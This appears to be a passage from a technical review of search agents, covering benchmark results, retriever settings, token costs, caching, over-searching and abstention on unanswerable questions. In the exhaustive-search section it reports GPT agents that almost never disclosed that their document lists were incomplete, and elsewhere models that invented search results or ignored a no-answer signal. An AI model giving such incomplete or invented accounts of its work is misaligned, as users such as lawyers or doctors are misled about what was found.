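Differences in reading ability explain little of the spread in scores. In the oracle condition, where the models were given the evidence, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. For another 6% of the questions, the evidence was too long for Qwen3-32B's context window, so the gap might have been even smaller. When the models had to search, GPT-4.1 scored 35.4% and Qwen3-32B scored 10.4%.

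Qwen3-32B often didn't search at all, even though it was instructed to use the search tool, and it wrote poor queries when it did. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever, it found 7.8% of the evidence, while the top five results for the unedited question contain 14.5%. Search-R1-32B was trained to search, but on questions that a few searches can answer, and it found only 10.2%. A fixed program that sent the question straight to the retriever would have found more evidence than either model. With BM25, both models did slightly better than the unedited question, which works very badly as a keyword query.

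These results are from August 2025 and no longer reflect what small open models can do. DR-Tulu2-4B, which has an eighth as many parameters as Qwen3-32B but was trained on long searches, has since reached 53.1% on BrowseComp-Plus.

A better retriever helped every agent. Switching from BM25 to Qwen3-Embedding-8B raised GPT-5's score by 14 points and slightly reduced the number of searches it made. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 more than doubled their scores. The weaker searchers may have gained more because GPT-5 could recover from a failed search by trying another query.

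More reasoning effort also helped. The gpt-oss models have three settings:

| Model and effort | Accuracy | Evidence found | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B, low | 13.4% | 17.4% | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium | 29.9% | 41.3% | 13.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B, high | 34.6% | 49.3% | 23.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, low | 24.9% | 22.5% | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, medium | 37.6% | 43.5% | 9.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high | 42.9% | 52.6% | 18.4 |

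gpt-oss-20B made nearly 13 times as many searches at high effort as at low effort, and its accuracy was 21 points higher. Most of the gain came by medium effort, and the last ten searches added less than five points. The effort setting also changes how long the model thinks between searches, so the extra searches may not account for the whole gain.

Making many searches isn't enough on its own. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B made slightly more searches than GPT-5 with the same retriever, but it found 49% of the evidence while GPT-5 found 79%. The difference must come largely from the models' search queries.

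An agent can also find evidence and fail to use it. Claude Opus 4 found 14 percentage points more of the evidence than GPT-4.1 but answered hardly any more questions correctly. One cause of such failures is the 512-token limit. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two per question. Qwen3-32B gained only 1.3 points, mainly because it rarely opened a document.

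### Word matching with better settings

BM25's low scores in these tests may be due more to its settings than to its method. *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) paired newer models with a BM25 retriever adjusted for long documents.

BM25 has two main settings, k₁ and b. The first controls how much repeated uses of a word add to a document's score. In a document of average length, a word that appears f times contributes an amount proportional to f / (f + k₁). With the default k₁ of 0.9, ten mentions count 1.7 times as much as one; with the value of 25 that Hsu and colleagues used, they count 7.4 times as much. The difference matters in a 5,000-word document, where a single mention may be incidental but ten suggest that the document is about the subject. The second setting, b, controls how strongly BM25 adjusts for length. Hsu and colleagues raised it from 0.4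 to 1, the full adjustment, so that long documents didn't rank highly just because they contain more words.

Pi-Serini also gives the model more control over what it reads. Each search retrieves up to 1,000 documents but shows extracts from only the first five. The model can look further down the list without searching again, or open a document and read part of it. The harness blocks the tools and prompts the model to answer after three and a half minutes, then ends the run at five minutes.

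| System | Retriever | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original harness | BM25, default settings | 58.3% | 23.2 |
| GPT-5, original harness | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.0% | 21.7 |
| GPT-5, Pi-Serini | BM25, adjusted | 74.6% | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Pi-Serini | BM25, adjusted | 73.3% | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Pi-Serini | BM25, adjusted | 69.8% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5, Pi-Serini | BM25, adjusted | 83.1% | 13.5 |

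The first two rows are Chen's runs, which Hsu and colleagues graded again with a different model. The same answers from GPT-5 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 70.1% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, 71.7% with a second judge on Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard*, and 73.0% here. GPT-5 in Pi-Serini leads GPT-5 with the embedding retriever by 1.6 points, which is therefore too small a difference to matter. But its 16-point gain over the original BM25 run is large, and the same judge graded both runs.

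That gain can't be attributed to retrieval alone. Hsu and colleagues emphasise that Pi-Serini's searches returned 90.5% of the evidence for GPT-5, compared with 61.7% in the original run. But Pi-Serini's figure counts everything in the lists of 1,000 results, most of which the model never looked at. GPT-5 saw extracts from only 62.7% of the evidence documents, almost the same share as in the original run. It used half as many searches, and it could now open promising documents, which it did about four times per question. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from reading beyond the first 512 tokens.

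Changing BM25's settings affected the results even when the tools stayed the same. On 100 questions, adjusting the default settings raised GPT-5.4's score from 64% to 82% and the share of the evidence it retrieved from 51% to 70%. The sample seems easier than the full 830-question test, where GPT-5.4 scored 73.3%, so the gain on the full test may differ from 18 points.

Returning longer lists helped much less. When Pi-Serini retrieved 1,000 documents per search instead of five, the lists contained 95.8% of the evidence instead of 70.5%. But the share that GPT-5.4 saw never rose above 74.7%, because it rarely looked past the first results. Allowing an hour instead of five minutes raised accuracy by only one point in the 100-question sample.

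Claude Opus 4.7 scored 13 points below GPT-5.5 even though both had the same tools. Hsu and colleagues examined some of the questions where the two differed and found that Claude often settled on a weak candidate answer and kept running searches about it. GPT-5.5 more readily abandoned a candidate and returned to the original clues. GLM 5.1 made the same mistake as Claude when it settled on Uttarakhand and missed Idaho.

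Good keyword search is therefore enough for strong results on this collection, but not for the best ones. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with CORE, the harness that retrieves and reranks short passages. That is 22 points more than it scored with Pi-Serini, and slightly more than GPT-4.1 scored in 2025 when given all the labelled evidence. On this small collection, failed searches cause few wrong answers for a strong current system.

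### Searching files without an index

Programmers often search files with grep, a command that prints every line containing a given word or pattern. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models search the BrowseComp-Plus documents in this way, which they call direct corpus interaction. The model writes commands to search the document files, without a retriever or index. It combines commands to find text that meets several conditions, and reads the lines around a match.

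With Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose from 69.0% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B to 80.0% with file commands, and the cost of the full test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The file-searching agent was right on 176 questions that the retriever agent got wrong, and the reverse was true for 76. (These counts imply a gap of 12 points, slightly more than the reported 11.)

In 142 of those 176 cases, the retriever agent had already found at least one gold document, and in 59 it had found all of them. So most of the gain came on questions where the retriever agent had found something useful but failed to get the answer from it. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano shows the same pattern on a sample of 100 questions. With file commands, it found 28% of the gold documents, about half as many as with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 45%.

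Li and colleagues attribute this to "localization", meaning how closely the agent narrows in on part of a document. They divide each document into equal segments and score an extract like this:

score = 1 − log(segments in the extract) / log(segments in the document)

The scoring formula rewards any short extract from a gold document, even one without the answer. For a document of 64 segments, an extract of 16 segments scores 0.33 and an extract of two scores 0.83. GPT-5.4 nano averaged 48.4 out of 100 with file commands and 21.7 with the embedding retriever. But grep returns short extracts by design, so a high score doesn't show that the agent found the right lines.

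A simpler explanation is that the agent could read past the beginning of each document. The retriever agents used the original BrowseComp-Plus setup, which shows only the start of a document unless the researchers add a tool for opening it. The Claude agents also used different harnesses. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same harness and document reader. On the 100-question sample, GPT-5.4 nano still scored 61% when it could only run grep and read files, which suggests that elaborate commands aren't essential.

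The method works less well on larger collections. Li and colleagues added unrelated documents to the collection and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 questions. Doubling the collection to 200,000 documents lowered accuracy by 13.6 percentage points and raised the number of tool calls per question from 38.5 to 86.9. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 runs reached the limit on tool calls. As the collection grows, a common word matches too many lines for the model to read. An index works better because it ranks the matches, and CORE still answered 68% of a small set of questions on a collection of 553 million documents.

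They also report a 31-point lead over earlier search agents on six single-fact and multi-hop datasets. Those agents used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, while theirs used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the lead probably comes more from the model than from the file commands.

### Finding every relevant document

A BrowseComp question has one answer, so an agent can stop once it finds that answer. Other research tasks require a complete list, such as every medical paper that reports kidney injury from a drug. It is much harder to know when such a search is finished, because the results don't make it obvious that a document is missing.

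In *MExAS* (November 2026), Zhang, Roth and Wolfson tested this on ten collections from fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. The full collections hold about 4,700 to 291,000 documents each, of which roughly 5% are relevant. The agents worked on random halves of each collection and could search the files and write and run programs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

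Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an F1 of 64.4%. When the agents did not have to search and only classified 100 documents from each collection, they scored 92.9–94.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding the documents is much harder than recognizing them.

The gap of about 30 points exaggerates the difficulty of searching, because half the documents in the no-search condition were relevant. Suppose a model accepts 93% of relevant documents and 7% of irrelevant ones. With 500 of each, it accepts 465 relevant documents and 35 irrelevant ones, for an F1 of 93%. With 500 relevant and 9,500 irrelevant documents, it still accepts 465 relevant ones but also accepts 665 irrelevant ones. Its precision falls to 41% and its F1 to 57%, even though it has read every document and judges them just as well.

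Recall is better evidence, since the share of irrelevant documents doesn't affect it in this way. GPT-6.1 Sol found 80% of the relevant documents when it worked on a tenth of each collection, but 48% on the full collections. GPT-6 Astra's recall fell from 84% to 53%, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell only from 84% to 81%.

The difference comes from how the models searched. The GPT models usually read a small sample, wrote rules to pick out similar documents, and ran the rules on the rest. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol had to find statements that contradicted the passage beside them. It printed 295 of the 290,956 documents and wrote rules based on negations, numbers and dates. It found 2,057 contradictions, or 17.7% of the total, and never saw text from 98.9% of the documents. Such rules miss contradictions that depend on meaning. In another task, GPT-6 Astra filtered claims by whether their words appeared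 in the evidence, so it missed one that swapped two reviewers' ratings.

Claude Opus 5.5 split the contradiction collection into 179 parts and had copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, read them. This raised recall to 79.7%, but only 54.9% of the documents it returned were correct. The copies had marked 5,161 documents as uncertain, and Opus accepted them all after checking 30.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote a program that gave every document to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model. The builder decided in advance what the model would read, as in fixed retrieval. The table gives averages over the ten tasks, using half of each collection.

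| System | Precision | Recall | Tokens used, relative to the collection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program, GPT-6 Luna | 43.5% | 80.8% | 1.61× | $29 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.9% | 62.8% | 0.06× | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 69.6% | 0.08× | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9% | 81.9% | 2.56× | $317 |

The fixed program found almost as many relevant documents as Claude Opus 5.5 for less than a tenth of the cost. It also accepted more irrelevant ones, but a stronger model could check the documents it accepted, which would be far fewer than the whole collection. When a task requires judging every document in a collection of this size, there is little reason to let a model decide which ones to skip.

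In 184 of their 200 runs, the GPT agents also never acknowledged in the final message that their search was incomplete. In 72 of its 100 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 said that its results might be incomplete, and in another 27 it mentioned a narrower limitation. A lawyer or doctor who received GPT-6.1 Sol's list would usually have no warning that more than a third of the relevant documents were missing.

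## What searches cost and when they are wasted

The search engine's fee is often only a small part of what a search costs. A search agent runs up costs in several ways:

- The model generates tokens for its reasoning, its queries and its answer. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists $40 per million generated tokens for Claude Fable 5.2.
- The model reads the retrieved text, at $8 per million tokens, and reads it again at every later step. Anthropic estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for the PDF of a research paper.
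- The provider charges for each search. Anthropic's fee is $10 per 1,000 searches, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list has the same figure, so one search costs a cent.
- The user waits for the search engine, and then for the model to process the results. A search that depends on the one before can't start until that one has finished.

### Why input grows faster than the number of searches

The harness sends the model the whole history at each step, so the model processes early results many times. Suppose the instructions and the question take up 2,000 tokens. Each search adds 4,000 tokens to the history, of which the model wrote 500 and the search engine returned 3,500. A run with n searches has n + 1 steps, because the model also has to write the answer, and the total input is:

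(n + 1) × 2,000 + 4,000 × n(n + 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of n. Ten searches take 242,000 input tokens and twenty take 882,000, 3.6 times as many. This growth is largely why agents used several times as many tokens as fixed pipelines in the earlier comparisons.

Providers reduce the cost by caching. They store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. For Claude Fable 5.2, storing a million tokens costs $10 and reading them back costs $0.20. In the run with twenty searches, the history contains 82,000 tokens, which cost $0.82 to process and store. The other 800,000 input tokens are repeats, which cost $0.16 to read from the cache.

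The table applies these prices to the example and includes generated tokens and search fees.

| Searches | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| 5 | 72,000 | $0.75 | $0.40 |
| 10 | 242,000 | $2.26 | $0.78 |
| 20 | 882,000 | $7.68 | $1.60 |
| 40 | 3,362,000 | $28.12 | $3.48 |

With caching, the cost is roughly proportional to the number of searches, except in very long runs, where the squared term matters. In this example, the total cost of rereading equals the total cost of first reading after about 100 searches. For most other Claude models, cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price instead of a fortieth, so the two totals are equal after about 25 searches.

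*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) reports figures for a real agent that also resends a growing history, GPT-6 Astra controlling a robot. Cached text made up 91.5–97.0% of its input and, even at a tenth of the normal price, accounted for 44.0–70.5% of the cost. (For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, the cached price is a twentieth of the normal one.) Search agents can also use far more text per search than the example assumes. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026), agents used 762,000 to 846,000 tokens per question while making only seven to ten calls to search for evidence.

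*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much caching saved for agents that researched questions on the web. It cut costs by about 80% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also started replying 6–31% sooner. But every session began with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and caching these alone saved about as much as caching the whole history. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about long searches, where search results fill most of the context and caching the history should matter more.

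Caching also fails if the start of the prompt changes. A harness that puts the current time at the top of its instructions loses the whole saving. Deleting or shortening old search results makes the model reprocess everything after the change, so for a few steps a shortened history can cost more than the long one it replaced.

### Questions that no search can answer

Some searches are wasted because the question has no answer to find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, researchers at Apple and Duke University tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions are of three types:

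- The answer is unknown, as in "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"
- The question has a false premise, as in "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
- The question lacks context, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state.

The researchers paired the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar subject and length, so that the models couldn't tell them apart by style. The search tool returned three 100-word passages from an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and the models could use it up to ten times per question. A model abstained correctly if it said it didn't know, pointed out the false premise or asked what the user meant. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses and agreed with a human on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions.

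Each cell gives the average score without search, then with search.

| Question type | Right answers, answerable questions | Correct abstentions, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% |
| Missing context | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% |
| Overall | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% |

According to the paper, search improved answer accuracy by 13.3 percentage points (a relative increase of 24.0%) and reduced correct abstention by 7.0 points (a relative decrease of 12.8%).

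Most of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost an average of 2.5 points, and one of them, Kimi K2, gained half a point. (The nine models' scores without search average 53.6%, not the reported 54.7%, so the overall fall is closer to six points.) Search seems to make models less willing to abstain, but the effect was small for most of these models.

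If a correct abstention is worth as much as a right answer, searching does better on the reported averages unless about two-thirds or more of the questions are unanswerable, which would be unusual for most products. But a confident false answer can do more harm than an abstention, and counting that harm would lower the threshold.

The questions with missing context, which make up 43% of the unanswerable half, are also debatable. Someone who asks for the capital of Georgia may be happy with "Tbilisi", yet the test counts that answer as a failure unless the model mentions the ambiguity.

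### Tokens per correctness

The Apple and Duke researchers combined cost and accuracy in one measure, tokens per correctness (TPC). It adds up the cost of all the questions and divides by the number of correct responses, which include correct abstentions. The cost of one question is:

cost = generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches

Suppose a model answers ten questions without searching, reading 100 tokens and writing 200 for each. The cost per question is 200 + 0.25 × 100 = 225. If six answers are correct, TPC is 2,250 / 6 = 375. With one search per question, the model reads 600 tokens and writes 200, so the cost per question is 200 + 0.25 × 600 + 500 = 850. If seven answers are correct, TPC is 8,500 / 7, or about 1,214. Searching added 6,250 to the total cost for one more correct answer, but TPC only partly reflects this because it averages the cost over all seven correct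 answers.

The figure of 500 tokens per search doesn't follow from the prices the paper gives. At $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million generated tokens, one search costs as much as 8,333 tokens. The figure happens to match Claude Opus 5.5's prices today, since a one-cent search costs as much as 500 of its generated tokens. TPC also leaves out caching and delay, so it is better for comparing systems than for predicting a bill.

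Searching doubled the average TPC of the nine models, from 382 to 765. The researchers also varied how many times o4-mini could search, but this time they used the model's own search tool, so the figures are not comparable with those averages.

| Maximum searches | Correct responses | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

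Accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches. The overall share of correct responses hardly changed after three, because losses on unanswerable questions cancelled out further gains on answerable ones. Correct abstention fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with a limit of 19.

Another test cut each successful run short to find how few searches would have produced the same correct response. Six models made an average of 0.62 searches when 0.36 would have been enough. The paper reports this as 70.5% over-search, but it amounts to about one unnecessary search for every four correct responses. The last necessary search could also be identified only in hindsight.

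### Effort, noise and long conversations

Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled TPC, from 517 to 1,492. Answer accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, a difference of about three questions, and correct abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven. The researchers interpret this as over-search, but TPC also counts reasoning tokens, so the model may have reasoned for longer without searching more.

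The deep research version of o4-mini had a TPC of about 38,900, which is 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search and 38 times that of ordinary o4-mini with search. It had the highest answer accuracy of the three and the lowest abstention. OpenAI built it for long investigations, so the result is mostly a reason not to send it short questions.

TPC was also higher when models searched poor document collections. Six models averaged 2,607 with a noisy collection of web text that excluded Wikipedia, 3.6 times the 733 they averaged with current Wikipedia. Answer accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, to 70.1%, and abstention stayed about the same, so the extra searching may have compensated for the worse documents. *DeepStress* (2026) reports that GPT-based agents also generally searched more as document quality fell, especially at high reasoning effort. Most specialised open-weight agents made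 few searches whatever the quality.

In conversations of up to nine turns, GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on the last question when the earlier ones were all answerable. When the earlier questions were all unanswerable, its abstention held steady or improved slightly. Costs rose in both cases, but some of the increase is unavoidable because the model has to read a longer history.

### Why a failed search looks like too little effort

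People mostly write about what they know, so a search for the winner of the 2030 World Cup will find articles about the host countries and the qualifying rounds, but probably none that says nobody knows yet. A model that finds no answer can't easily tell whether the answer doesn't exist or the query was bad, and trying again is reasonable if the query was bad.

The Apple and Duke researchers had GPT-4o-mini label the documents that six models retrieved for unanswerable questions. Negative documents indicated that the question had no answer, while positive ones seemed to support an answer. Models correctly abstained 89–99% of the time when they found only negative documents, compared with 16–20% when they found only positive ones. But for the five models with published counts, only 13–22% of the retrieved documents were negative.

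In one case, Kimi K2 was asked for the coordinates of Atlantis. Without search, it explained that nobody has confirmed a location. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania that some enthusiasts favour as the site.

The link between negative documents and abstention may not be entirely causal. Writers are more likely to discuss why a question has no answer if the question is famous, and a model may have already learned in training that such a question has no answer. When the researchers added ten artificial negative documents per question to the collection, abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suspect that the retriever ranked many of these documents too low to reach the models, so the test doesn't show how much of the link is causal.

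### Instructions to abstain, and their price

The researchers also tried three remedies that need no training. They told the models that a question might be unanswerable, added worked examples of abstaining, or had the models judge whether the question was answerable before they began. The table gives averages for six models.

| Remedy | Right answers | Correct abstentions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
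| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warning in the instructions | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Judging the question first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Negative documents added | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Each of the three changes to the instructions raised abstention by 10 to 13 points, lowered answer accuracy by 1.5 to 1.8 points, and lowered the cost per correct response. If right answers and correct abstentions count equally, each change improves overall results only when more than about 12–13% of questions are unanswerable.

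The averages hide large differences. With the warning, Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.5 points of answer accuracy and Qwen3-235B lost none. The worked examples may also have flattered the result, because they closely resembled the test. One asked who will be the American president in 2050. (Training can also discourage unnecessary searches, as Tang and colleagues showed.)

All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and the questions come from existing test sets rather than real users. It is unclear how often current models would abstain on the same questions.

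*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests newer models with a search tool that can return a message that the collection has no answer, instead of the nearest passages. Two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained about 3.4 times as often with this tool, and their invented answers fell by 84%. Their accuracy on answerable questions did not change, but they also made just as many searches. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 ignored the message and answered from memory, and Search-R1 invented search results. A message worded as a direct instruction worked better than an explanation, and a mild warning had no effect.

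Agents sometimes keep querying sources that they themselves have judged useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), they did so even when they could see a running count of those judgments.

### Searches that find nothing new

Even on hard questions that are answerable, most searches find no new evidence. Liu and Zhu checked every search by their six agents against the labelled evidence in BrowseComp-Plus. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches returned no new evidence document, and the median run had only two or three that did. Some of the unsuccessful searches were still worth trying, so not all of them count as over-search.

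Runs that ended in a wrong answer had 1.9 to 2.9 times as many searches as runs that ended in a right one, and about half or more of the runs with wrong answers never found a gold document. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test on Korean subjects, shows the same pattern. With a limit of ten searches, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong. Doubling the limit lowered accuracy by one point for one model and raised it by four for another.

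Across 1,600 runs by 16 models in *LongSearchEval* (2026), no measure of search activity had a correlation above 0.14 with the quality of the result. These correlations may understate the benefit of searching, because models search longer on questions they find difficult and fail more often on those questions. For a single model, more searching can go with higher accuracy, as it did when gpt-oss-20B ran at higher effort on BrowseComp-Plus.

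One remedy is to limit the number of searches. Liu and Zhu estimate that stopping after 20 would have kept 86–92% of their agents' right answers, and stopping after 40 would have kept 97% or more. These figures are upper bounds because they assume that a model that had found a gold document before the limit would still have given its eventual right answer. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices above, stopping a 40-search run after 20 saves $1.88 of its $3.48 cost. But for a model that gets 70% of answers right, that limit would lower accuracy by at least 5 to 10 percentage points. This loss may be acceptable in a free chatbot, but probably not in legal work.

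### What cheaper tokens change

Token prices have fallen, but search fees have not. Claude Opus 4 costs $75 per million generated tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20. Anthropic charged $10 per 1,000 searches when Claude 4 was new and still does.

Search fees therefore matter most with cheap models. In the example with twenty searches and caching, the fees come to 20 cents, about an eighth of the total with Claude Fable 5.2. With Claude Haiku 5.5, all the tokens cost about 2.4 cents, so the fees are nearly 90% of the total. An unnecessary search on a small model wastes mainly the fee, and a builder may save more by changing search provider than by shortening the prompt. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses a price of $0.50 per 1,000 searches, a twentieth of what Anthropic and OpenAI charge. A company that searches its own files pays no such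 fee, but it has to run the index.

Selective search can also be unnecessary when tokens are cheap. When Zhang and colleagues tested exhaustive search, reading every document with GPT-6 Luna cost less than searching selectively with GPT-6.1 Sol, even though it used roughly 27 times as many new tokens.

Lower prices don't reduce delay. A model can reduce it by sending several queries at once, and it then rereads the history less often. In Liu and Zhu's tests, gpt-oss-120b made 1.6 times as many searches as GLM 5.1, but because it sent them one at a time, it needed three times as many rounds, about 32 per question instead of 11.

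## How memory and misleading results distort answers

A search agent can answer a question correctly without learning anything from its searches. It may recall a likely answer, search for it by name and find a page that confirms it. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026), a study and test, examined how much stored knowledge contributes to agents' scores on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts.

The researchers first tested six models without any tools. The models answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then let models search the BrowseComp-Plus collection as usual, but had removed every evidence document from the index, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model got right in at least one of four attempts.

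| Model | Closed-book | Searching, evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

The 44.5% is an outlier, since the other five models could answer about a fifth to a quarter of the questions from memory. But every model did much worse when it searched than when it guessed. The paper concludes that useless results lead agents to abandon right answers they already had.

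### Why fruitless searches lowered the scores

The two conditions also had different instructions. The closed-book prompt told the model to make its best educated guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told it to note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. A model that half remembers an answer and finds nothing to support it may therefore decline to give it. The scoring counts declining as wrong, although many users would prefer it to a guess.

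Some runs may also have reached the limit of 250 steps or 256,000 tokens, at which point the harness prompted the model to answer from the information it had gathered. That prompt didn't clearly allow the model to guess from memory. The paper doesn't report how many runs ended in abstention or reached a limit, so we don't know how much of the drop those runs explain.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave models passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. Gemma 4 abstained in 8.5% of its responses without passages and 57.8% with them, and Qwen3.5 went from 2.0% to 41.8%. The rate for gpt-oss-120b rose only slightly, from 29.0% to 31.9%, and Nemotron almost never abstained. These rates are only a rough guide because most of the prompts also suggested a wrong answer, and the rates might differ without one.

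Abstention could therefore explain much of the drop for some models, but probably not all of it. The average score fell by about three-quarters, and a model got credit for a question if any of its four attempts was right. For abstention alone to cause that drop, a model would have to abstain almost every time on most of the questions it could answer.

Unfinished runs seem an even weaker explanation for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When Liu and Zhu ran it on BrowseComp-Plus with the evidence in place, it left 0.7% of questions unanswered, compared with 9.8% for GLM 5.1 and 16.5% for Kimi K2.6. Runs probably last longer when there is nothing to find, so these rates may understate how many questions go unanswered in the blocked condition. A fairer experiment would ask for a best guess in both conditions and count abstentions separately.

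Pagadala and colleagues found more direct evidence that agents abandon right answers. In some runs, they began the conversation with the correct answer, worded as an uncertain guess, and then let the agent search. Qwen3.5 ended with the right answer in only 46% of these runs and Nemotron in 34%. Some of the failures were runs without a properly formatted answer.

### Where the queries come from

*LiveBrowseComp* also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. This share passed 60% in later rounds.

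This is weaker evidence of reliance on stored knowledge than it sounds. BrowseComp questions don't name their subject, so an agent has to propose candidates. Kimi K2.6, for example, worked through its own list of American states, searching for one after another until it reached Idaho, and the method worked. Searching from guesses is harmful only if the agent sticks to them after the results suggest a different answer.

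The researchers also measured how often agents used the evidence they retrieved, counting a piece of evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. The rates were 32.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, 31.5% for Kimi K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM 5.1. Yet GLM 5.1, which had the lowest of these rates, was the most accurate of the six models in Liu and Zhu's tests, answering 74.1% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. Ignoring a piece of evidence must often be harmless, perhaps because the agent has already seen the same fact or uses it later.

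### Questions about recent facts

The researchers wrote 335 new questions to keep models from relying on stored knowledge. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. They drew on databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and left out famous events. Three people tried each question, and the researchers dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

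All the models scored below 2% closed-book. The table compares how eight of the eleven models scored on the two tests when they could search, with scores averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
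| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its own scores range from 14 to 36 and average about 29.

The new questions might be harder, so the researchers had people try both sets, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. The participants solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, which is good evidence that the sets are equally hard for people. It is weaker evidence that they are equally hard for agents, because the agents all relied on one search service that may cover obscure new pages poorly.

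The size of the drop also suggests that stored knowledge does more than supply answers. The drop averaged 30 points for the six models in the blocked-search test, but those models could answer only 26% of BrowseComp-Plus questions closed-book, even with four attempts. Either stored knowledge also helps an agent decide where to look, or the new questions are harder for agents in some other way.

The paper's claim that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance on the new questions seems too strong. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With 335 questions, a gap of a few points between models' scores may be chance. The clearest exception is DeepSeek V3.2, which came last on BrowseComp but beat five models on the new test.

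A test like this soon becomes outdated. Claude Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff is later than the test, so the model may have learned some of the tested facts in training.

### Replaying a model's own mistake

An agent that starts with a wrong belief has to find the right page, read it, revise that belief and then answer. A wrong answer doesn't show which of these steps failed. Pagadala and colleagues designed experiments to separate them.

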